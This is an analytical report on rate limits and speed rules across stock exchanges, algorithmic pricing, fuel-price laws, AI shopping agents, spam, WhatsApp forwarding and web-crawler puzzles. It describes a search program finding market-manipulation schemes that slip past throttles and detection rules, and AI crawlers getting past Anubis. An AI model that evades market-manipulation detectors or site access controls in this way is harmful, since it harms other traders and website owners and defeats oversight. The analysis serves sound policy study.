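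This can shut out an honest market maker. Suppose it posts four quotes a minute, replaces them each minute and trades on one in twenty. After five minutes it has placed 20 orders and cancelled 19, or 95%, so the throttle stops it from quoting until its first orders are more than 30 minutes old. It then quotes for five minutes before the throttle stops it again, so it is active for only ten minutes of the hour. If the throttle covered only the last two minutes, it would never count more than eight orders and would never take effect.

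The simulated results are similar. The table gives the average volume traded by a large market maker, which followed a fixed script and wasn't a language model. Volume is in lots, the simulator's unit of quantity.

| Length of session | No controls | Throttle and limits on each order | The same, plus a cap on total quantity offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 60.5 | 26.4 | 51.8 |
| 60 minutes | 300.6 | 51.2 | 74.4 |

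With all the controls on, the market maker lost 14% of its volume in the short session and 75% in the long one. The short session ended before the throttle could shut the market maker out repeatedly, so a brief test greatly understated the loss. In a separate set of 12-minute sessions, turning off only the throttle brought volume almost back to normal, which suggests that the throttle caused most of the loss. A smaller market maker and two programs that bought shares gradually lost no volume.

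Nandi and colleagues also let two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade in the simulator. As a market maker, Sonnet traded about 15% less with the controls on. Most of its rejected orders had broken a limit on how many different prices it could quote, so this drop is weak evidence about throttles. The models also made only one decision a minute for 12 minutes, far less often than an agent could in practice.

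The simulation also tested an order-to-trade ratio as an alarm for manipulation. The alarm went off in 76% of sessions with manipulative schedules designed by a search program. It also went off in 22 of 100 sessions of the honest large market maker, but only one of 400 sessions of other honest traders. Busy market makers look much like manipulators when judged only by counts of messages and trades.

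### How traders can avoid the limits

There is little sign that traders moved to other exchanges on a large scale to avoid charges, a risk the Government Office for Science warned about in 2012. In Italy, the quantity on offer fell across the main exchange and its rivals combined, so it hadn't simply moved. Friederich and Payne suggest that rival exchanges depended on Milan for prices, or that the same few market makers supplied them all.

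A firm can avoid a threshold on the number of messages by splitting its activity between accounts, but this does not help when the charge depends on the ratio of messages to executed orders. An account in China that sends 500 messages in a second is above the threshold, while two accounts sending 250 each are below it. If the firm in the Oslo example divided its million messages and 10,000 executed orders equally between two accounts, each would still have a ratio of 100, and the total fee would be the same. AI companies also face the problem of customers opening several accounts to get around a limit.

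Traders can get around a limit on messages per trade by combining businesses with high and low ratios. Suppose a firm sends 200 messages per trade when trading its own money, and five per trade when handling customers' orders. If both businesses make the same number of trades, the combined ratio is 102.5, just above Milan's threshold. With twice as many customer trades, it falls to 70. Milan counted all of a firm's business together, which gave large brokers an advantage over specialised market makers.

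Exemptions can also encourage traders to change how they place orders. A firm in Oslo could avoid the fee by leaving each order in place for slightly more than a second, which is what the exchange wanted. The firm could also switch to orders that cancel themselves if they can't trade at once. These were exempt no matter how many it sent, although the exchange still had to process them.

A throttle based on cancellations may miss the manipulation it is meant to stop. In one scheme that the search program found in TradeGauntlet, a trader displays a large order to move the price and then cancels it. The trader then displays another, trades a small amount on the opposite side and cancels the second order. The trader cancels only two of every three orders, well below the 90% that triggers the throttle. The scheme also didn't trigger the simulator's separate rules against manipulation, and it gained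 about 81% as much from moving the price as a cruder version did. With price movements from real shares, the program's original schemes triggered those rules in about half to three-quarters of sessions. After the program had practised on real prices, its new schemes triggered them in only about a tenth of sessions.

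## Limits on how fast algorithms set prices and make deals

Many online shops use software that tracks rivals' prices and responds to them. A shop that reprices faster than its rival can raise both shops' profits at their customers' expense, whereas a fast trader profits at the expense of whoever posted a stale quote. AI agents that shop on people's behalf may create a race more like the one on an exchange, because in one experiment they usually accepted the first offer they received.

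### How a faster seller raises prices

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models sellers that change their prices at different speeds. Its two-seller example works as follows, with dollar amounts added.

Two shops sell similar products, and each sells 100 items a week when their prices are equal. For each dollar that one shop undercuts the other, it sells ten more items and its rival sells ten fewer. If *p* is a shop's mark-up over cost and *q* is its rival's, the shop's weekly profit is *p*(100 − 10*p* + 10*q*), which is highest when *p* = 5 + *q*/2.

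If both shops set prices once a week at the same moment, both choose a mark-up of $10 and earn $1,000. Neither can earn more by changing only its own mark-up, because it would sell 90 items at a mark-up of $11 or 110 at $9, and earn $990 either way.

Now one shop buys software that reprices almost instantly, while the other still changes its prices weekly. If the slow shop raises its mark-up to $11, the fast one raises its own to $10.50, so the slow shop sells 95 items and earns $1,045. If the slow shop cuts its mark-up to $9, the fast one drops to $9.50, and the slow shop earns only $945. The slow shop therefore does best by going up to $15, and the fast one then goes up to $12.50. The slow shop sells a quarter less than before but earns $1,125, and the fast one earns about $1,563.

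A smaller speed advantage has a smaller effect. Let *α* be the share of the week's customers who arrive after the fast shop's first chance to react. The slow shop's best mark-up is then 30/(3 − *α*). If customers arrive evenly and the fast shop can set *n* prices a week, *α* is (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Fast shop sets its price | Slow shop's mark-up | Fast shop's mark-up | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
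|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Twice a week | $12.00 | $11.00 | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| Daily | $14.00 | $12.00 | $1,120 | $1,440 |
| Hourly | $14.96 | $12.48 | $1,125 | $1,557 |

The shops have made no agreement, and neither threatens to punish the other. This is a version of Chesterman's problem, in which prices are high but a regulator has nothing to prosecute. Brown and MacKay found in a later model (*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, 2025) that a fast firm can push prices substantially higher if it can also commit to its pricing rule for several periods, even if its rival cares only about short-run profit.

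The slow shop has no reason to catch up, so there is no arms race here. If it matched its rival's speed and both set the best price at each moment, both would be back at $1,000. In the twice-a-week case, two equally fast shops would each give up as much as 8% of their profit to be the slower one. The harm here comes from higher prices, whereas much of the harm on an exchange is wasted spending on speed.

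### Making both sellers slow

A rule that let both shops change prices only once a week, at the same moment, would bring the mark-up back to $10. Brown and MacKay briefly mention that such a rule could restore simultaneous pricing.

A limit on how often sellers can change prices also needs a shared schedule, much as a batch auction does, because the timing matters as much as the frequency. If one shop could change its price only on Mondays and the other only on Thursdays, each would still have days to respond to the other. Brown and MacKay cite a 1988 model by Maskin and Tirole in which sellers that take turns can keep prices high.

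Making both shops fast is less reliable, because a program can commit its owner to a rule. Suppose each shop's software sets its mark-up at $10 plus a third of the rival's. Each shop ends up with a mark-up of $15 and earns $1,500, as much as it would in a cartel. If one shop cut its mark-up to $12, its rival's would drop to $14 and the first shop would earn only $1,440, so neither has a reason to move from $15.

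Brown and MacKay also suggest banning algorithms that use rivals' prices, or restricting the automated collection of those prices. Shops could still respond quickly to a shortage or a surge in demand, which they couldn't do under a weekly limit on price changes. But a regulator would have to inspect the software to enforce such a ban, whereas anyone can check a weekly limit by counting price changes.

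### Prices at five online retailers

To see whether real sellers differ in how fast they change prices, Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They did not identify the retailers in their results. Two could change prices within an hour, one once a day in the early morning, and two once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

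The fast retailers responded to the slow ones' price changes. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more price changes on that product than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

The model predicts this pattern, but people may also pay more at a pharmacy's website because they trust it or already shop there. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs didn't explain most of the gap. They then fitted a larger version of the model to the data, allowing for differences in demand. In that version, average prices were 5.2% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. This figure comes from a simulation and depends on the model being right.

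Online sellers could also pay to reprice faster. In a 2021 letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown pointed out that one repricing service charged $249 a month to react within 90 seconds, or $79 to reprice hourly.

Evidence from German petrol stations fits less well. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that in areas with two competing stations, prices were higher only when both had adopted the new pricing technology. That looks more like two committed programs, or collusion, than one fast seller with a slow rival.

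### Fuel-price rules in Western Australia and Austria

For reasons unrelated to AI, governments have limited how often petrol stations may change prices. Western Australia's rule is closest to the one in the model. Under its FuelWatch scheme, which began in 2001, stations report the next day's price by 2 p.m. and must keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m., so no station can respond to a rival's price on the same day.

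Stations still coordinated under the rule. In a 2019 study of Perth that Brown and MacKay cite, Byrne and de Roos found that the leading companies gradually taught the others to raise prices together on a fixed day of the week, and that margins grew. Although stations could not react within the day, they could learn from one week to the next. The study doesn't show what margins would have been without the rule.

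Austria restricts price increases at petrol stations but lets stations cut prices at any time. It has limited increases since 2009 and has allowed them only at noon since 2011, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026). In March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the government decided to allow only three increases a week, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Maßnahmen zur Dämpfung der Treibstoffpreise*.

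Economists disagree about whether the Austrian rule helps drivers. In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues describe two empirical studies, from 2020 and 2021, as inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices. They also cite work by Obradovits and by Denter on how such a rule could raise what drivers pay.

### Germany's noon rule

Germany copied the Austrian model on 1 April 2026. Under the Bundestag's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (2026), a package of fuel laws, petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, had supported such a rule, according to the Bundestag (2026). Before the change, stations often changed their prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles of sharp rises and gradual falls.

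Jung and colleagues compared margins (the price without taxes and fees, minus the wholesale price) at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, which adds roughly €3.60 to a 50-litre fill-up, including value-added tax. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week. It was largest at small and independent stations, and nearly a cent smaller at the big chains.

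The rule did make prices easier to follow. They now peaked once a day, just after noon, and were lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon. Drivers who could choose when to fill up knew to go in the morning, but someone who ran low on a long afternoon drive paid more.

The petrol result is suggestive, but the rule applied to every station at once, so there was no comparison group. It also took effect a month into an energy crisis and two days before Good Friday. Jung and colleagues controlled for wholesale prices and holidays, and petrol margins had been fairly steady beforehand, unlike diesel margins. They found no significant change in diesel margins, and suggest this is because diesel buyers are more sensitive to price and stations hesitated to raise diesel above €2.50 a litre. The difference could equally mean that something other than the rule was affecting petrol.

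Brown and MacKay's model suggests one way the rule could raise prices, although neither study tests it. A station that cuts its price at 2 p.m. can't raise it again for 22 hours, while its rivals can match the cut within minutes. The cut therefore wins few customers, and it is expensive if it turns out to be a mistake. The German rule still allows the quick response that discourages price cuts in the model. It also gives stations a fixed time each day to raise prices together.

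Later reports are consistent with fuel prices that change less often but are no lower. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation found that stations were down to six or seven price changes a day and that fuel had probably not become cheaper. In September, as the upper house of parliament took up the rule, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for drop in prices had not happened.

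Some stations also broke the rule, and by July the authorities had penalised hundreds of them, according to Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026). German stations have to report every price change to a central database, which should make violations easy to find. In December the government settled the details of a temporary cap on fuel prices and station margins from January 2027, according to The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026). Unlike the noon rule, the cap restricts the prices themselves.

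### AI buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has live music. It searches a directory, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The agent is told to find the cheapest option that meets every requirement, and a purchase counts as a success only if it meets them all.

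The market had up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open-weight models.

When Bansal and colleagues tested whether the order in which proposals arrived mattered, agents usually chose the first and rarely the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. The researchers put the typical advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. With such agents as customers, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from better food or lower prices.

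Taking the first offer is harmless if the others are no better. This was true in a companion test of whether a business's place in the search results mattered, because the three businesses were identical. A third experiment gives a stronger sign of harm. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened partly because agents accepted poor early proposals and partly because they had more information to handle.

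Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the bias may have shrunk. Two later papers are related but do not repeat the test. Before measuring what a model prefers, *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, checks that the model isn't simply taking the first proposal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) studies haggling between one buyer and one seller. The final price of a camera was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and lowest when the buyer made the first offer. The opening number influenced the result here, rather than the order of arrival as in Magentic Marketplace.

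### Collecting offers before choosing

Batching offers would probably help these buyers more than delaying every agent equally. Bansal and colleagues tested neither rule, so this is an inference from how the two rules work.

Suppose an agent asks three restaurants for the same meal. The first offers it for $24 after 2 seconds, the second for $21 after 5 seconds, and the third for $18 after 9 seconds. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $24. If the marketplace delays every message by ten seconds, the offers arrive after 12, 15 and 19 seconds, and the agent still pays $24. If the marketplace instead holds all offers until ten seconds have passed and delivers them together, the agent can compare them and pay $18. The restaurants then have a reason to compete on price, as traders do in a batch auction.

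The agent might still favour whichever offer is at the top of the batch. The results on search order are fairly reassuring, because GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three positions about equally often. But a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third-listed business 57% to 67% of the time. Shuffling each batch would at least stop the same seller from benefiting regularly.

A marketplace may not need to impose this rule, because a customer's agent can choose to wait for three offers or ten seconds, whereas the owner of a stale quote can't make fast traders wait. If developers can train or instruct agents to do so reliably, a market-wide rule adds little. It would matter more for customers with cheap or badly configured agents, or if sellers began making offers that expire after a second.

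Some evidence suggests that agents can trade through simple auctions. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's question and the winner pays its own bid. In simulations, these auctions achieved most of the possible benefit, and losses were often far below the theoretical worst case. The simulations examined how agents bid and did not test whether auctions correct a preference for early offers.

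### Pauses and circuit breakers for agents

A mandatory delay would make an agent wait between deciding and acting in the market, much like the minimum reaction time in Slesinsky's letter. The best evidence on such delays comes from stock exchanges such as IEX, which uses the wait to reprice orders. If a shopping agent had to pause before payment, a better offer could arrive or the customer could notice that the agent was about to buy the wrong item, but the pause would help only if the agent or the customer checked again before paying.

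Delays can also slow programs that react to each other. Brown and MacKay recount how one Amazon bookseller's software set a book's price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. From a hypothetical starting price of $100, reaching that level would take about 52 rounds. If each program reacted within 90 seconds, this would take a little over two and a half hours. At one round a day, it would take more than seven weeks, which would give people plenty of time to notice the problem but wouldn't ensure that anyone checked.

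A circuit breaker works without anyone watching. If a marketplace suspended any listing whose price had doubled, it would have suspended the book's listing after three rounds. The rule would also halt some sellers with good reasons to raise prices, such as a sudden shortage. It would do nothing about the two shops in the earlier example, whose prices are stable but too high. For markets run by AI agents, the case for circuit breakers rests mostly on such examples and on experience with stock exchanges.

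### Market rules as part of alignment

In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that training agents well is not enough if the market rewards bad behaviour. If the fastest message wins, an agent that learns from its results will learn to compete on speed. They therefore want researchers to treat the rules for ordering and matching offers as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

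The paper proposes describing those rules in mathematical logic so that designers can prove some properties in advance, for instance that a market always respects its own priority rules. It is much harder to prove whether traders will find a profitable way to exploit the rules, because that depends on their strategies. The paper contains no experiment and relies on earlier research into races and batch auctions.

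The pricing example supports their argument in a way they don't discuss. Both shops' programs do what their owners want, and customers still pay more, so training each program to serve its owner better would not help. But Germany's noon rule is a warning that changing the rules can also give sellers new reasons to keep prices high.

Someone also needs the power to set the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company could immediately impose a pause on its own agents, and a marketplace could batch the offers that pass through it. On the open internet, a fast seller could avoid both limits by contacting buyers'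 agents directly.

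## Message caps against spam and rumours

Unlike a high-speed trader, a spammer doesn't need to be first. Spam can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it, because sending one more email costs almost nothing. A cap on messages could help, but it is harder to enforce than a cap on trading orders. An exchange knows which firm is behind each order, while an email provider often can't tell whether fifty accounts belong to fifty people or to one.

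### When another account pays for itself

Suppose a provider allows *n* messages per account, and a new account costs *a*. Each message costs *k* to send, a share *c* of recipients respond, and each response brings in *r*. The sender earns *c* × *r* − *k* per message on average, so it pays to open another account as long as

*c* × *r* − *k* > *a*/*n*.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, a 2004 analysis of charges for email, Laurie and Clayton tentatively estimate that spam gets three responses per 100,000 emails. They value a mortgage lead at $50 and put the going price of sending an email at 0.005 cents. These figures imply a gain of 0.145 cents per message. If each account can send 1,000 messages, the spammer makes $1.45 before paying for the account, which yields a profit if a new account costs $1 but a loss if it costs $2.

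| | Response rate | Revenue per response | Gain per message | Value of a 1,000-message account | Value of a 100-message account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam, 2008 | 0.000008% | about $100 | 0.0008 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.08 cents |
| Mortgage spam, early 2000s | 0.003% | $50 | 0.145 cents | $1.45 | 14.5 cents |
| Spam as effective as requested marketing | 1% | $50 | 50 cents | $500 | $50 |

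The first row describes a campaign in which nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases. Its assumed sending cost is zero because the emails came from hijacked computers. The last row is hypothetical and uses a typical response rate for promotions people signed up to receive. If AI made spam much more persuasive, the same cap would deter far less of it.

When accounts are free, *a*/*n* is zero and the size of the cap doesn't affect whether spam is profitable. *n* also has to cover all the messages sent over an account's life. A cap of 100 messages a day allows 3,000 if the provider takes a month to close a spammer's account, so quick bans matter as much as low caps.

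Spam filters make caps more effective. A filter that blocks 99% of a campaign's messages cuts the response rate to a hundredth of what it was, so even a cheap account may cost the spammer more than its capped messages earn.

WhatsApp ties each account to a phone number, which makes new accounts harder to get than free email addresses. Even so, in 2024 it told the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, that it was banning more than 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, so many senders evidently still found new numbers worth getting.

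### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp's best-known limits target rumours that ordinary people pass on. These people earn nothing from forwarding and are unlikely to open extra accounts to get around the limits, so a little added effort may be enough to stop them.

WhatsApp first tightened its forwarding limit after mobs in India murdered more than two dozen people following false rumours about child kidnappers that spread on the app. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it can't read them, which rules out most ways of filtering by content. In July 2018 it began a test that lowered the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 256 to 20, or to five in India. It also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos in India, according to Fortune (2018).

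| Date | Limit on forwarding | Effect reported by WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20 chats at once, or 5 in India | A significant fall in forwards |
| January 2019 | 5 chats at once worldwide | Forwards down by over 25% |
| April 2020 | 1 chat at a time for messages already forwarded at least five times | Such messages down by over 70% |
| May 2022 | 1 group at a time for messages already forwarded once | No figure given |

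The 70% drop in viral message forwards is WhatsApp's own figure, announced about two weeks after the change, in the first months of the pandemic. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) quotes the company's statement. There was no comparison group, and people may already have been forwarding less as the first alarm about the virus passed.

Users can also get around the limit by copying the text and pasting it into one chat after another, as Gadgets 360 pointed out. A pasted message counts as new, so some of the fall may reflect copying. This is less of a problem for videos and images, which are harder to copy by hand.

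### Stopping a rumour or slowing it down

A forwarding limit can stop a mildly interesting rumour but only delay an alarming one. Suppose every group has 100 members, and everyone who forwards a message sends it to as many new groups as the limit allows.

If one reader in 200 forwards the rumour, each group has half a forwarder on average. Under a limit of five, each group passes the rumour to an average of 2.5 more, so it keeps spreading. A limit of one cuts that average to 0.5, and the rumour soon dies out.

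Now suppose the rumour is frightening enough that three readers in 100 forward it. Each group then passes it to 15 others under a limit of five, and to three under a limit of one. The rumour grows in both cases, but it reaches more than half a million groups in the fifth round of forwarding under the higher limit and in the twelfth under the lower one.

WhatsApp's April 2020 rule also takes effect late, because the stricter limit applies only after a message has passed through a chain of five forwards. By then the mild rumour would be reaching about 98 new groups per round and the frightening one about 760,000. The 2022 rule removes much of this delay by restricting messages after the first forward.

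In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with real networks. They collected data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They then simulated how a rumour would spread with forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256. The lower limits slowed it by about ten times, and by up to a hundred times compared with 256, but highly viral content still reached the whole network.

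This result follows partly from the basic model's assumption that nobody loses interest, which gives any rumour that can spread at all unlimited time to reach everyone. Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which messages expire, with the limit set at five. A message that lasted 100 steps of the simulation reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 reached nearly all of them. They didn't compare different limits in this version, although that would have better tested whether a limit can stop a rumour. In their data, 80% of images disappeared within two days, so a tenfold delay could make many rumours go stale.

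A delay could also give fact-checkers or the police time to respond, but perhaps not much. When Melo and colleagues ran the simulation with the timing of real image-sharing in India, a rumour reached 60% of users in about 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. They suggest disabling forwarding for suspect messages early in their spread. WhatsApp would then need a way to recognise particular messages, which a plain forwarding limit doesn't require.

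Harmful messages still circulated widely after all these changes. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, studied 5.2 million messages from nearly 6,000 groups in Uttar Pradesh, India. Volunteers donated the messages, which dated from October 2023 to June 2024. About 74,000 of them, or 1.4%, had been through at least five forwards. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a paper on the tool for collecting such donations, puts the share at around 1% in both India and Brazil.

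Liu and colleagues estimated that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda passed through longer chains and reached more groups than other heavily forwarded messages. This supports limits that tighten as the chain grows, because they restrict the most harmful messages the most. But the study has no data from before the limits were introduced, so it can't show how much the limits helped.

### Paying for email with computation

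A provider could make each message take more work to send instead of limiting the number of messages. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time from senders instead of money. Someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice a few seconds of work per email, but a spammer who sends millions would run out of time.

The best-known version is hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a long, random-looking number. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a trial number together, changing the trial number until the hash begins with a required number of zeros. In binary, 20 zeros take about a million attempts on average, and each further zero doubles the work. The recipient's computer can check the answer with one hash. Because the address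 is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse the answer for another recipient.

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want $1 a day in profit. They also thought the price advertisers paid per email could return to its earlier high of 0.1 cents. At that price, the computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To limit the computer to 2,000 emails, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

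An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers would buy machines that solved the puzzles perhaps four times as fast, and allowing for this, the limit was only about eight times the average user's needs.

Hijacked computers made the problem worse. Spammers who control other people's machines pay for neither the hardware nor the electricity, so *k* stays close to zero however hard the puzzle is. Only the number of machines limits how much spam they can send. In mid-2004 people received about 47 billion spam emails a day and 25 billion legitimate ones. If spammers had a million hijacked computers, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. Each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, and the average computer would need nearly six hours a day to send its 60 emails.

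Honest users also vary a great deal in how they send email. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two daily limits would have blocked some email from 0.6% and 1.6% of customers, respectively. But many people turned on their computers only when they wanted to send something, so their computers could not work through puzzles overnight. Measured by the hour, the two limits would have affected 5% and 13% of customers.

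Back objected that senders could limit proof of work to their first message to each recipient. In a mailing-list reply titled *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might well change the figures but said it would add many complications. According to CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable for email.

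CircleID also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to set the difficulty of each computer's puzzle by its reputation. More than 95% of computers that suddenly began sending email were sending spam, so giving newcomers a hard puzzle would inconvenience few honest people. But a spammer who hijacks an established computer also gets its good reputation.

### Anubis and AI crawlers

In 2025 website owners revived computational puzzles to defend against crawlers, programs that were downloading web pages in bulk, largely for AI companies. Crawlers can overload a small site even if every page they request is public. Anubis, a free program, makes each visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before letting it into the site.

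With the default settings, the puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts, and a correct answer gives access for a week. In *Anubis*, Ormandy calculated in August 2025 how much computing time a crawler would need. A small cloud computer of a kind that Google provides free can make about 2 million attempts a second, so it solves the puzzle in roughly 0.03 seconds. It would need about six minutes a week to get into all 11,508 websites that Ormandy assumed were using Anubis.

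The puzzle is thousands of times easier than the one Laurie and Clayton thought necessary for email, and a crawler solves it once a week no matter how many pages it downloads. Requiring a solution for each page wouldn't help much at this difficulty, because downloading 100,000 pages would take an extra 52 minutes of computing on the same free machine. A puzzle hard enough to trouble an AI company would make the site unusable on an old phone, and Ormandy notes that people with weak devices were already complaining.

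Anubis did work for a time, but for a different reason. Most AI crawlers couldn't run JavaScript, the code that web pages execute in a browser, and so couldn't attempt the puzzle. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, an explanation by the program's developer, acknowledges that Anubis admits any crawler that solves it. In practice, Anubis tested whether a visitor's software could run JavaScript, and its developer could expect the test to fail once crawlers gained that ability.

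According to *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, Codeberg, a Berlin-based site where programmers share code, reported that by August 2025 some AI crawlers had learned to solve the Anubis puzzles and were severely slowing the site. Developers only have to teach a crawler to pass once, and each further site then takes almost no extra effort.

The puzzles can also keep out useful crawlers. Techaro's official description of Anubis warns website owners that some search engines will probably stop listing their sites.

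### AI-made spam, songs and books

Generative AI reduces the work of writing a message. Previously, spammers could keep the work per message negligible only by sending everyone the same text. The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam the company detected in April 2025. That share doesn't show whether people were getting more spam than before.

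The growth in volume is clearer in music. The French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks had first exceeded half of daily uploads that summer, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA* (Belfiore, 2026).

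These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of listening, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, uploaders use software to play their own tracks and collect the royalties. Having many tracks helps them avoid detection, because a few plays of each attract less suspicion than a million plays of one.

Deezer has relied on detection instead of an upload cap. It labels AI tracks, leaves them out of recommendations and pays no royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. Belfiore reports that Deezer also planned to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months. Because Deezer can recognise most AI music, it has less need for a limit that ignores content than a platform without a reliable detector would.

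If each account could upload only ten tracks a month, for example, uploaders would need 270,000 accounts to keep up the current flow. It is hard to decide whose uploads to count, because most music reaches streaming services through distributors that represent many artists. The distributors would have to enforce the cap and check that 270,000 artists were really different people. Under the same cap, a record company would need almost 42 years to upload 5,000 old recordings.

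Some AI tracks are wanted, too. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of people who switched to Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. Some had probably added them without knowing, since 74% of streaming users in the survey believed they had none.

In September 2023, amid concern about AI-written titles, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day and said that very few would be affected. The cap allows more than 1,000 books a year, far more than anyone writes unaided, so it leaves honest authors much more room than Laurie and Clayton could find for email. A determined AI publisher can still publish many books within the limit. Opening extra accounts to get around the cap is relatively hard, because Amazon needs tax and bank details before it can pay royalties.

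### Newsletters and other honest bulk mail

Some people have good reasons to send thousands of messages. Laurie and Clayton estimated that mailing lists made up about 40% of legitimate email in 2004. If every email required a 346-second puzzle, one computer would take 40 days to send a newsletter to 10,000 subscribers. Laurie and Clayton therefore assumed that subscribers would accept all mail from their lists without requiring puzzles. Someone then has to decide which lists to exempt, and spammers will try to get exemptions too.

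WhatsApp's limits also affect many harmless messages. A fact-checker working with Liu and colleagues labelled 628 much-forwarded items as misinformation, hate speech or propaganda, and 1,149 as ordinary content, including advertisements, news and good-morning greetings. When the Mozilla Foundation asked WhatsApp to add a pause before forwarding during elections, the company refused, partly because the pause would obstruct more harmless messages. Mozilla replied that outsiders couldn't judge whether the existing limits were enough, because WhatsApp hadn't explained how it measured their success against disinformation.

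An email provider could reduce the burden on honest senders by starting each account with a low cap and raising it after months without complaints. A spammer who keeps opening new accounts would be stuck with the low cap, while an established newsletter could reach all its readers. A charity that opened an account for an emergency appeal would still face the low cap. Old accounts would also become more attractive to thieves. At the mortgage spammer's 0.145 cents per message, a stolen account that can send 10,000 messages a day earns $14.50 a day, compared with about 3 cents for a new account limited to 20.

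## AI persuasion and whether a rate limit would weaken it

A propagandist using AI can message many people, as a spammer does, and can also have a chatbot argue with each of them for 15 minutes. The campaign's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change in their opinions. Limits on the speed or length of the chatbot's replies might reduce the change per person, while a quota on new conversations would reduce the number of people reached.

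### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Each participant chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average.

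The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points in a chat but only about 6.9 with a single 200-word message. A month after chatting with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

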